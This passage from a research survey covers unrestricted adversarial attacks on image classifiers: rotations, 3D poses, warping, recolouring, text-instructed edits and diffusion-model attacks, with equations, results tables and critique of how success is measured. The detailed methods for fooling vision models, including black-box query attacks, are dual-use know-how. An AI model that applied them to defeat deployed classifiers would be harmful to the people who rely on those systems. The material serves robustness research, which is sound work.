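| Faces | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Labelling every pixel | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

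For comparison, Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on images from the attack by Song and colleagues. These classifiers also resisted attacks well, with accuracy on attacked MNIST digits rising from 12.8% to 84.5%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points across MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that their own images are closer to real ones and therefore more useful for training.

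Wrong labels may be another reason for the difference. People had rejected more than a tenth of the MNIST images that Song and colleagues made, and training on those images with their intended labels would teach the classifier mistakes. Poursaeed and colleagues left out images that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, which should have removed many poor ones. The datasets also differ, and an MNIST classifier that starts at 99.5% accuracy has little room to improve. Poursaeed and colleagues do not report what happens when a classifier trains on the same number of unaltered Style-GAN pictures, so the gains of about half a percentage point on scenes and faces may come from the extra pictures rather than the attack.

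## Rotations, viewpoints, colours and other structured changes

A generative network can produce too many images for any search of its latent codes to try them all. Rotating and shifting a photograph takes only three numbers, so researchers can test settings across the whole range and map the ones a classifier gets wrong. They can do the same for the camera's angle to an object. Warps and changes of colour or texture take far more numbers, and attacks that use them again search for one failure at a time.

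### A grid of rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, moved the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 pixels on ImageNet. Their grid had 31 angles, 2° apart, and five shifts in each of two directions, which makes 775 versions of every image. An image counted as correctly classified only if the network got all 775 right. They compared this with three cheaper attacks on ordinary networks, whose accuracies were:

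| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps did slightly less damage than a single random transformation. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. Inside a norm ball, by contrast, different searches tend to reach peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one a search finds. Rotating and shifting an image involves only three parameters, which also leaves a search few ways around a low peak.

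The failures were concentrated in certain images. If every ImageNet image had the same chance of failing and the ten random tries were independent, only about 1% (0.6339¹⁰) would survive all ten, but 47.83% did. Most images failed at few grid points, while a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more.

The angles at which the ImageNet network misclassified a photograph often formed several separate intervals. For example, the network might be wrong at 10°, right at 14° and wrong again at 20°. These intervals may still belong to one adversarial region, because they could be connected through adversarial images that are not rotations of the photograph.

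Adversarial training against small pixel changes raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid only to 6.02% and lowered MNIST accuracy to 1.20%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images worked well for MNIST (95.79%) but barely helped on ImageNet (32.90%). Engstrom and colleagues reached 52.76% on ImageNet by drawing ten random transformations of each training image and using the one with the highest loss. Adding a vote over several random transformations of the test image raised this to 56%.

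Rotating a photograph can push its corners out of the frame, which might have explained some of the errors. But the attack still worked when the group first added a black border to the images so that nothing was lost. The group relied on the limited range of movement to keep the labels valid, whereas *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) used human evaluation. Its attack also has three parameters, but these distort the perspective, as if the camera had moved. In that evaluation, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of MNIST and SVHN images.

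### Objects in random poses

Rotating a flat photograph can't show an object from a new viewpoint. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore used a 3D renderer to place 30 detailed models, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random poses against a plain background. Each pose had three parameters for rotation and three for position. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of views at ordinary angles and distances, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09% over random poses.

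That figure depends heavily on the poses allowed. The ordinary views used camera distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, while the random poses varied the depth over a range of 28 units. An object 28 units away covers about a twelfth of the area it covers at 8. The network's correct answers were mostly for closer objects, and some of its errors must be on pictures that people would also find hard. Alcorn and colleagues say that naming an object in an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task.

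They also measured how much a correctly labelled pose could change before the network made an error, varying one parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10°, and moving the object 2 pixels sideways could be enough. But the network had labelled only about 3% of poses correctly, so many of the starting poses were probably close to an error already.

Poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with at least 90% confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. Matching wrong labels are better evidence that the networks share weaknesses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases and ResNet-50 did in 27.7%, whereas a random guess among a thousand classes would almost never match. YOLOv3, an object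 detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5% of the poses it was given.

Later tests with less extreme poses found smaller losses. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rotated 17 objects around one axis at a time without changing their size. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, and networks trained on very large datasets did best.

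People have little trouble with such rotations. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two names for each object. They were right 98.9% of the time on rotated objects, compared with 70.1% for the best of five vision networks. The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network had already misclassified almost half of the rotated images. On the rest, the best vision network scored 82% and people were still close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7% on all the rotated images, so even in 2024 not every system had this weakness.

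### Maps of viewpoint

In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) kept each object in the centre of the picture and varied only two camera angles, the direction around the object and the height above the horizon. Steps of 3° in both angles gave about 4,000 views per object, few enough to map completely. They did this for 100 objects and four networks.

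Some maps contained "traps", patches of failure surrounded by views that the network labelled confidently. Inception-v3's confidence in one teapot dropped from 100% to almost zero after a small rotation. The four networks also tended to fail at the same angles, which suggests that ImageNet has few photographs from those angles.

A complete map quickly becomes too expensive. With 180 values for each of eight parameters, it would need 180⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore developed a way to grow a region outward from a single viewpoint. For one angle u, let f(u) be the network's confidence in the correct class, [a, b] the current interval and [A, B] a slightly wider one. The method moves a and b to reduce

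L = (∫ from A to B of f − ∫ from a to b of f) − ∫ from a to b of f

The bracket is the total confidence in the margins just outside the interval, and the last term is the total confidence inside it. The interval therefore grows while confidence is high for the views at its edges and stops where confidence drops. With 1 − f in place of f, the same procedure finds an interval of failures.

With several parameters, the interval becomes a box, and the method estimates the totals from the box's corners, so eight parameters take only 512 pictures per step. However, a trap in the middle of the box does not affect the corners, so the box can grow over it.

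Hamdi and Ghanem compared networks by the average size of the confident box as a share of the whole map. ResNet-50 had the largest, at 16.79%, followed by VGG-11 at 9.72% and AlexNet at 8.87%. Inception-v3 had the smallest, at 7.92%, although it was the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs. Each box covers only one confident region, and a network may have several, so these percentages don't measure the share of views that each network gets right. ResNet-50 may have had an advantage because the researchers kept only objects for which its average confidence was high enough.

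### What a chart leaves out

Even a chart of two or three parameters has gaps between the tested values. The ImageNet grid of Engstrom and colleagues tested shifts 12 pixels apart. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how modern networks represented about 40% of test images. The 31.42% accuracy on the grid is therefore an upper limit on accuracy over the full range of rotations and shifts, and a finer grid could give a lower figure.

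A chart also holds everything else fixed. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the combined accuracy by multiplying the accuracies for rotation alone and size alone. If a network is right 80% of the time under each change separately, it would be right about 64% of the time under both. Two charts that each show fairly high accuracy can therefore miss a much larger area of failure where the changes combine. This probably explains part of the gap between Abbas and Deny's results and the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues found.

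A chart for one object is also a poor guide to other objects of the same class. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on random poses of their 30 objects, which cut its error on those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%.

Later work on viewpoints mostly searches for adversarial viewpoints instead of mapping them. ViewFool builds a 3D representation of a real object from photographs and learns a distribution of viewpoints that fool the classifier. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes these viewpoints as not diverse enough and introduces a faster search for varied ones to use in training. It is hard to tell how much of the failing area such a search covers without a map for comparison.

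### Smooth warping

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Each pixel p in the new image takes its value from a point in the original that is displaced by (Δuₚ, Δvₚ). If that point falls between pixels, its value is a weighted average of the four nearest. In place of a norm on pixel values, the attack penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

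L_flow = Σ over p, Σ over neighbours q of √[(Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²]

Stretching or tearing the image raises this penalty. Shifting the whole image by any distance adds no penalty, because all the displacements are equal. The attack uses L-BFGS to minimise the sum of a loss that pushes the classifier towards the wrong label and L_flow multiplied by a small weight.

The attack adjusts two numbers for every pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. That is too many for a grid search, but it lets the attack aim for any wrong label. The attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images for ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Against networks adversarially trained only on pixel changes, it succeeded on 28 to 50% of images, while two standard pixel attacks succeeded on at most 9% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10.

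People who saw a warped ImageNet photograph beside its original for two seconds picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. They weren't asked to name the object.

Xiao and colleagues describe the changes as smooth deformations, like natural variations in handwriting. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) disputes this because, in its experiments, the attack tended to shuffle pixels within small areas rather than bend the object's overall shape, whatever the weight on the penalty. If so, the attack is closer to an ordinary pixel attack than its description suggests.

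### Colour and texture

An attack can shift hue and saturation across a whole image using two numbers. The effects would be easy to chart, but this is a weak way to make a classifier output a chosen label. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier attack of this kind produced the chosen ImageNet label only 1.20% of the time. Their own colour attack has many more parameters. To keep the result natural, it uses a *colourisation network*, which is trained to add plausible colours to black-and-white photographs.

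The network receives the brightness of each pixel and a few hints, which are small patches of the original colour. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions, but not the network's weights, until the classifier gives the wrong label. To choose the starting hints, Bhattad and colleagues divided each image into eight groups of similar colours and took 50 hints from the four groups whose colours the network was most certain about. This keeps a road grey, for example, but allows an umbrella's colour to change.

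They also tried changing the network's weights, which removed this restraint. The colours became unrealistic but showed what the classifier associates with each class. For example, the attack turned the road blue to make the classifier label a car as a tench, a kind of fish.

The texture attack changes the victim image so that its *Gram matrices* move closer to those of a source photograph from the target class. These matrices record how often pairs of visual features occur together anywhere in an image. The attack sets no norm limit on the change. It chooses a source photograph that already resembles the victim image, and it stops after a small, fixed number of steps, before the image starts to look like a painting.

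Both attacks made three ordinary ImageNet networks predict the chosen label for about 98 to 100% of images. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-152, colour changes succeeded 10 to 19% of the time, texture changes 2 to 7%, and pixel changes about 1.4%. In side-by-side comparisons, people took the recoloured images for the real ones 43 to 48% of the time, depending on the settings, and the retextured ones 41 to 43%. As with warping, people were judging which image looked real, not what it showed.

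### Edits described in words

By 2026, image editors could follow written instructions, so an attacker could search over sentences. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, used three kinds of edit: a new background, different weather or atmosphere, and different materials or colours. Their method sees only the classifier's confidence scores and may query it at most 100 times per image. It works as follows:

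1. Gemma 4, a model that handles text and images, looks at the photograph and writes one instruction of each kind.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out each instruction separately.
3. The classifier scores the edited images. The attack score is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the right one, so a positive score means success.
4. Starting with the best instruction, the method adds the others one at a time and keeps each addition only if it raises the score.
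5. If no edit has succeeded, Gemma 4 writes new instructions based on which earlier ones did well or badly.

The results on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs are below, next to the best of four earlier query-based attacks:

| Network | Success | Average queries when successful | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.10% | 9.10 | 82.62% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.22% | 13.76 | 49.39% |
| Swin | 89.34% | 12.76 | 23.93% |
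| DeiT | 88.03% | 11.73 | 26.59% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.90% | 11.23 | 32.12% |
| MambaVision | 77.90% | 14.48 | 20.85% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.87% | 7.75 | 44.30% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.69% | 6.11 | 52.78% |

The comparison favours the new method because it can replace the whole background, while most of the earlier attacks were designed to stay within a norm ball. The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, which fits the other evidence that resistance to small pixel changes gives little protection against larger, meaningful changes.

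Gemma 4 checked label validity automatically by comparing each successful image with the original, and rejected it if the main object had changed or the edit looked implausible. The same model had written the instructions, so it was not an independent judge, and Song, Go and Jung report no human ratings. They did count an attack as a failure if the classifier's answer was a class named in the instruction. However, an instruction can add something to an image without using its class name. For example, ImageNet has a class called "lakeside", and a classifier that gives this label to a dog moved to the edge of a lake has made at most a small mistake. The true success rates are probably lower than those in the table, but measuring the difference would require human labels.

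Images made to fool one network often fooled others. For instance, those made against ConvNeXt fooled the ten other networks at rates of 40.5% to 63.3%. Song, Go and Jung also reused the instructions unchanged on 21,500 new photographs of the same classes, and networks mislabelled 42 to 44% of the results on average. These figures apparently include photographs that the networks would have mislabelled without any edit. Simpler instructions, written without the three categories, feedback or combining steps, gave 27 to 31%, so the search added about 12 to 15 percentage points.

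## Misclassified images made with diffusion models

An attacker who runs an image generator can choose its instructions and also interfere at any of the many small steps in which it builds a picture. Most of today's generators are *diffusion models*, which start from static and gradually remove noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogs eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers. Some attacks add the classifier's gradient while the model removes noise. Others turn a photograph into a latent code and alter the code, and newer ones also change the prompt.

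Adversarial images made with diffusion models look realistic and fool strong classifiers. It is less certain that they still show what their makers intended, because published comparisons mostly use automatic scores instead of human judgement.

### Making a picture by removing noise

During training, a diffusion model sees photographs mixed with different amounts of noise. At step t, a photograph x₀ becomes

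x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. A network ε_θ(x_t, t, c) learns to predict the noise, given a condition c such as a class name or a written prompt. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

This estimate is poor when the picture is mostly noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 1 in the estimate, compared with 0.03 at ᾱ_t = 0.9. The model therefore moves only one step towards it and then predicts the noise again:

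x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ

This version, called DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Most generators also exaggerate the effect of the condition with *classifier-free guidance*. They make one prediction with the condition and one without it, and multiply the difference by a weight w greater than 1.

Because the steps are deterministic, one can run them in the opposite direction to turn a photograph into a noisy latent code. Denoising this code almost reproduces the photograph. The match isn't exact because the step from x_{t−1} to x_t requires the noise prediction at x_t. Since x_t is not yet known, the method uses the prediction at x_{t−1} instead.

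Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of these attacks, works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the compressed version has 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. The latent codes of most generative adversarial networks have far fewer numbers, so an attacker has much more freedom with Stable Diffusion.

### Adding the classifier's gradient at each step

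In *AdvDiffuser* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues alternated denoising with projected gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Denoise the current picture by one step.
2. If the classifier still gives the right label, move the picture in the direction that raises the loss, by an ℓ2 distance of at most λβ_t. Here β_t is the amount of noise that belongs to the step and λ is a fixed weight.
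3. When starting from a photograph, restore its main object by blending in the original photograph, with the same amount of noise, wherever a mask marks the object.

The later denoising steps remove much of what looks unnatural, so the remaining changes tend to resemble natural variation. The mask meant to protect the object comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM uses the classifier under attack, so if that classifier relies on the background, the mask may protect the background instead.

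Chen and colleagues used AdvDiffuser to make faces from scratch that would fool the male–female classifier Song and colleagues had attacked with an adversarial network. AdvDiffuser succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the older attack, and took about half as long per image. Chen and colleagues also used it to alter real photographs to fool a robust ImageNet network that keeps 38.1% accuracy under changes of 4/255. This cut the network's accuracy to 0.5%, and the altered images had an average LPIPS distance of only 0.05 from the originals.

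On CIFAR-10, the attack left three of the most robust networks with 9.8 to 11.8% accuracy. (The paper's table labels these figures success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy.) This is a strong result, since these networks keep over 80% accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget, but it falls short of the near-100% success the abstract reports.

AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao published in 2024, adds the gradient to the noise prediction itself. Let y be the class to draw, ỹ the wrong label and σ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t). The model then uses

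ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t) + w[ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t)] − sσ_t · ∇ log p(ỹ | x_t)

where p is the classifier's confidence and s sets the strength of the attack. The middle term draws the picture towards class y, and the last one draws it towards a confident wrong label.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, found that guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient tends to produce ordinary small perturbations. The picture looks almost the same as one made from the same noise without the gradient. They suggest that the diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural images, while the gradient pushes it to the nearest image that the classifier mislabels, which for an ordinary classifier is imperceptibly close.

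NatADiff makes three changes to avoid this. It shows the classifier the estimated clean picture x̂₀, because ordinary classifiers have not learned to read noisy ones. It averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, such as crops and rotations, which weakens the effect of tiny perturbations. It also uses a prompt that names both classes. If v_y is the change in the noise prediction caused by naming the true class, and v_both is the change caused by naming both, then

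ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t) + w(1 − μ)v_y + μρv_both − sσ_t · g

where g is the averaged gradient scaled to length 1, ρ is a fixed weight and μ sets the balance between the prompts. With μ = 0, the prompt names only the true class. With μ = 1, the model draws a picture that fits both names.

Collins and colleagues report that their attack succeeds about as often as earlier ones against the classifier that supplies the gradient, and transfers much better to other classifiers. However, an image that fits both labels may contain both objects. For example, if an image shows a dog standing beside a bicycle, the label "bicycle" is at most partly wrong.

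### Comparison with ImageNet-A

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of real, unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 mislabelled them. Other networks often mislabel them too. The usual explanation is that networks independently learn the same shortcuts. For example, a network that relies on the sea to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand.

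Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to exploit such shortcuts. They report that its images are closer to known natural errors than AdvDiff's are, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images. This shows that the two sets have similar visual content, but a classifier may still get them wrong for different reasons. For example, the shark on sand is misclassified because a familiar cue is missing, whereas NatADiff adds features of the wrong class.

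NatADiff images also transfer between networks. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026; not the AdvDiffuser group) tested NatADiff on eleven ImageNet networks, always with images made using other networks. Accuracy fell to between 30.1% and 38.2% on every network, although the designs varied widely. Average accuracy was almost the same on four adversarially trained networks (34.5%) as on the ordinary ones (34.3%).

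The images may exploit shortcuts that all the networks share, which would explain the even results, but this is unproven. We would also expect such results if many of the images really showed the wrong class or both classes, since every competent classifier would then disagree with the intended label. Human labels could separate these explanations. Another test would be to train a network on NatADiff images and see whether it improves on ImageNet-A.

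### Altering the code of a photograph

The content-based attack (2023), known as ACA, keeps the prompt and changes the latent code x_T of a real photograph. If g is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the code, it repeats

m ← m + g/‖g‖₁

x_T ← Π[x_T + η·sign(m)]

where m accumulates earlier gradients, η is the step size and Π keeps the code within a fixed distance of the original one. Calculating g exactly means working backwards through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. ACA instead uses the gradient at the final latent, before decoding, and multiplies it by a constant.

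However, a small change to a very noisy code can alter the whole scene. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, ACA added a second aircraft. DiffAttack avoids most such changes by running the photograph backwards through only the last few steps, when its layout is already fixed. It also disrupts how the diffusion model matches words to parts of the picture, while preserving the relations between those parts.

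Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, argue that the attacker has two conflicting preferences: to fool the classifier and to keep the picture consistent with the original. A single search for both can fool the classifier more often simply by spoiling the picture. Their method, APA, therefore handles the preferences one at a time. It first trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, to predict the noise in copies of the original picture. The diffusion model then tends to reproduce that picture even when the latent code changes.

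APA next alters the code with the same momentum rule as ACA, but also adds classifier guidance during the final denoising steps. To give the classifier a cleaner picture, it mixes the estimate x̂₀ with the original:

√(1 − ᾱ_t) · x₀ + (1 − √(1 − ᾱ_t)) · x̂₀

When 1 − ᾱ_t is 0.81, for example, the mixture is 90% original. The attack also randomly changes the size, padding and brightness of pictures from several steps and averages its gradients over them, so that the result depends less on the particular substitute classifier. The same search can alter the prompt's numerical representation instead of the latent code.

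Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, addressed the memory problem. Their method keeps two copies of the latent code, x and y, and denoises each using a noise prediction from the other:

u = ax + b·ε_θ(y)

v = ay + b·ε_θ(u)

Here a and b are the known DDIM coefficients. Given u and v, one can recover y from the second line and then x from the first. Another reversible step mixes the copies to keep them similar. The program can therefore recalculate earlier codes instead of storing them all, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

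IDATA also reduces visible artefacts by changing only the coarse structure of the latent code. It uses a wavelet transform to separate averages over small blocks from the differences within them, and alters only the averages. When added to the reversible steps, this lowered the LPIPS distance from 0.159 to 0.138, while the attack's success rate fell from 67.3% to 65.0%.

IDATA's advantage in transfer is small. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it fooled ten other networks 62.7% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack. The table's averages for Inception-v3 mistakenly include the substitute itself, and leaving it out lowers IDATA's average from 43.0% to 37.6%. With this correction, IDATA leads the best earlier attack by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points across the four substitutes. Such small leads call for caution. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*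 (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared transfer attacks under common settings and found that some published methods did not beat established baselines.

### Querying the target and changing the prompt

All the attacks on latent codes above need a substitute classifier. Chen and colleagues removed this requirement by querying the target itself during denoising. Let S(x) be the logarithm of the target's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong class. Their most effective version estimates the gradient by trying q random changes u_k to the code:

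ĝ = (1/q) Σ [S(x + ηu_k) − S(x)]/η · u_k

It then moves each number in the code by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of ĝ. The attack makes six updates, one before the last five of the 20 denoising steps and one after each of those five. With up to 60 queries per update, it uses at most 360 queries per image.

The team also tested two ways to change the condition. *Adaptive-target guidance* looks up the target's current runner-up class and adds the effect of naming it to the noise prediction:

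ε̂ ← ε̂ + s[ε_θ(x_t, c_runner-up) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

where ∅ stands for the empty prompt. *Target-search guidance* stays close to the original prompt. It estimates how small changes to the prompt's numerical representation c affect S, then uses c + η_c·sign(ĝ_c), which limits how far the meaning can shift.

The results below are averages over the eleven networks, except for the times, which are for ResNet-50:

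| Attack | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 | 115.3 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 | 0.250 | 87.3 |
| APA, full gradient | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 | 82.9 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | – | 90.3 |
| Queries, up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 | 10.3 |
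| Queries, up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 | 12.2 |
| Up to 665, with prompt search | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 | 22.4 |
| Up to 725, with strong runner-up guidance | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.164 | – |

APA corrected ACA's drift, since its images stayed closer to the originals. But its more successful version had the worst FID, and Chen and colleagues point out a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack. The two preferences evidently still conflicted after APA separated them.

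The new attack was faster and more successful, and its images were closer to the originals, but it solves an easier problem because it has access to the target's confidence scores and the transfer attacks do not. Changing the condition had little effect by itself. ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% with runner-up guidance and no search of the latent code, and 67.9% with prompt search.

The query attack also cut the average accuracy of the four adversarially trained networks to 9.6%. These networks belong to an older generation that includes the ensemble-trained Inception networks of Tramèr and colleagues, so they are a weaker test than the robust networks that AdvDiffuser attacked.

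A variant that uses only the target model's predicted labels became less successful with more queries. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200. The search ends on the decision boundary, so many of its images return to the correct class when the program rounds their pixel values to 256 levels to save them as files.

### From one photograph to a whole subject

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, treat an attack as drawing samples from a probability distribution:

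p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The victim distribution, p_vic ∝ exp(−c·f(x)), gives higher probability to images with a low loss f on the wrong label. The distance distribution, p_dis ∝ exp(−D(x)), gives higher probability to images close to the original. The logarithm of their product is −D(x) − c·f(x) plus a constant, so the most probable image minimises D + cf. This is the penalised problem of Szegedy and colleagues. The probabilistic version also describes every other image nearly as good, and D no longer has to be a norm. A diffusion model trained on the original image can supply p_dis, which makes the distance depend on content.

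Zhang and colleagues then replaced the single original with a whole subject, such as one particular corgi in any pose or place. They argue that a broader p_dis overlaps more with p_vic. To support this, they consider q(x) = exp(−βD(x))/Z(β), where a smaller β gives a broader distribution and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_vic to q, a measure of how badly q fits p_vic, changes with β at the rate

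E over p_vic of D − E over q of D

This is positive as long as images from p_vic are on average further from the original than images from q. In that case, lowering β reduces the divergence.

The theorem covers only broadening by β, not adding photographs of the corgi in new places. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds of distance distribution directly, and the broader one was closer to p_vic for every subject. However, they measured the divergence from p_dis to p_vic, the opposite direction from the one in the theorem. The two directions can give different results, so the experiment supports the general idea but does not confirm the theorem.

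For the attack, they took 26 subjects with five or six photographs each and added 30 generated pictures of each. They then trained a diffusion model on each set and targeted 30 wrong labels per subject. For each attack, they drew ten samples and kept the one for which ResNet-50 ranked the wrong label highest. If samples tied, a conservative version of the attack kept the one with the lowest confidence in that label, and an aggressive version kept the one with the highest.

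ResNet-50 gave the chosen wrong label to 97.82% of the images, compared with 59.23% when the same method used a single photograph and 84.23% for DiffAttack. The images transferred poorly to other networks. Even with the aggressive version, the chosen label appeared in another network's top five at most 11.54% of the time.

### Human ratings and automatic scores

FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in an Inception network:

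FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

This formula doesn't use labels, so if an attack turned a dog into a goose and a goose into a dog, the FID could stay exactly the same even though both intended labels would now be wrong. Even the unaltered photographs in the table above score 57.8, probably because a thousand images are too few to estimate Σ reliably, so only differences from that score are informative here.

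LPIPS compares each image with its original, so it can detect drift. But an image can drift and still show the same animal, as the corgi in a new pose does, and LPIPS can't be used for NatADiff, which has no original. IDATA's LPIPS scores are low partly because its loss includes LPIPS. Averaging over all images can also give good scores to attacks that often fail. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the query method with the best LPIPS (0.077) left the networks with 79.6% accuracy.

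The main comparisons in *AdvDiffuser*, *IDATA* and the study by Chen and colleagues use only automatic scores. Zhang and colleagues included a user study of how well each image preserved the original subject. The table compares the user study's results with two automatic scores, image similarity measured with CLIP and image quality rated by HyperIQA, a network that doesn't need an original for comparison.

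| Attack | User study | CLIP similarity | HyperIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, which changes colours | 0.186 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| ACA | 0.281 | 0.786 | 0.646 |
| DiffAttack | 0.758 | 0.809 | 0.555 |
| Probabilistic, one photograph | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.668 |
| Probabilistic, whole subject, aggressive | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.681 |
| Probabilistic, whole subject, conservative | 0.965 | 0.828 | 0.695 |

The colour attack ranked first on CLIP similarity and last with people. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between CLIP similarity and human judgement is about −0.14, so CLIP did not predict human judgement here. Zhang and colleagues write that their two versions beat the other methods on these measures, but this isn't true of CLIP similarity. HyperIQA came much closer to the human ranking, though it scored ACA well above DiffAttack, which people strongly preferred.

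The user study does not cleanly test label validity either. A strangely coloured dog is still a dog, so the colour attack's score of 0.186 suggests that people were judging more than the category. When an attack can change the whole background, a picture in which people recognise the corgi may also contain the object named by the "wrong" label, so a validity study should ask about both labels.

None of these comparisons measures how much of the adversarial region an attack covers. FID is sensitive to variety, but the usual test set has a thousand different photographs, so the results will be varied even if the attack changes each photograph in only one way. The divergence that Zhang and colleagues estimated measures how closely two distributions match, not whether the samples reach every part of their overlap. Chen and colleagues repeated their attack with three random seeds and found that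 average accuracy barely changed, so the attack is reliable, but it may find the same errors each time. Researchers could run each attack many times on one photograph and measure the spread and spacing of the results, as Gibson and colleagues did for ATLAS.

### Passing the image through a purifier

Diffusion models can also defend a classifier. *DiffPure* (Nie et al., 2022) adds a moderate amount of noise to each image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. The added noise obscures small perturbations, and the denoising produces an image resembling a natural photograph.

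DiffPure works well against many ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make adversarial images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Images made with repeated gradient-sign steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but succeeded against DiffPure only 8.7% of the time. Some norm-bounded attacks did much better against DiffPure, including one that spreads its changes over patches of pixels, which succeeded 38.3% of the time.

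Images from diffusion-based attacks have already been through denoising, so their changes are of a kind that denoising tends to preserve. Pan and colleagues tested this on Mixer-B, an ImageNet network, with images made on the same network:

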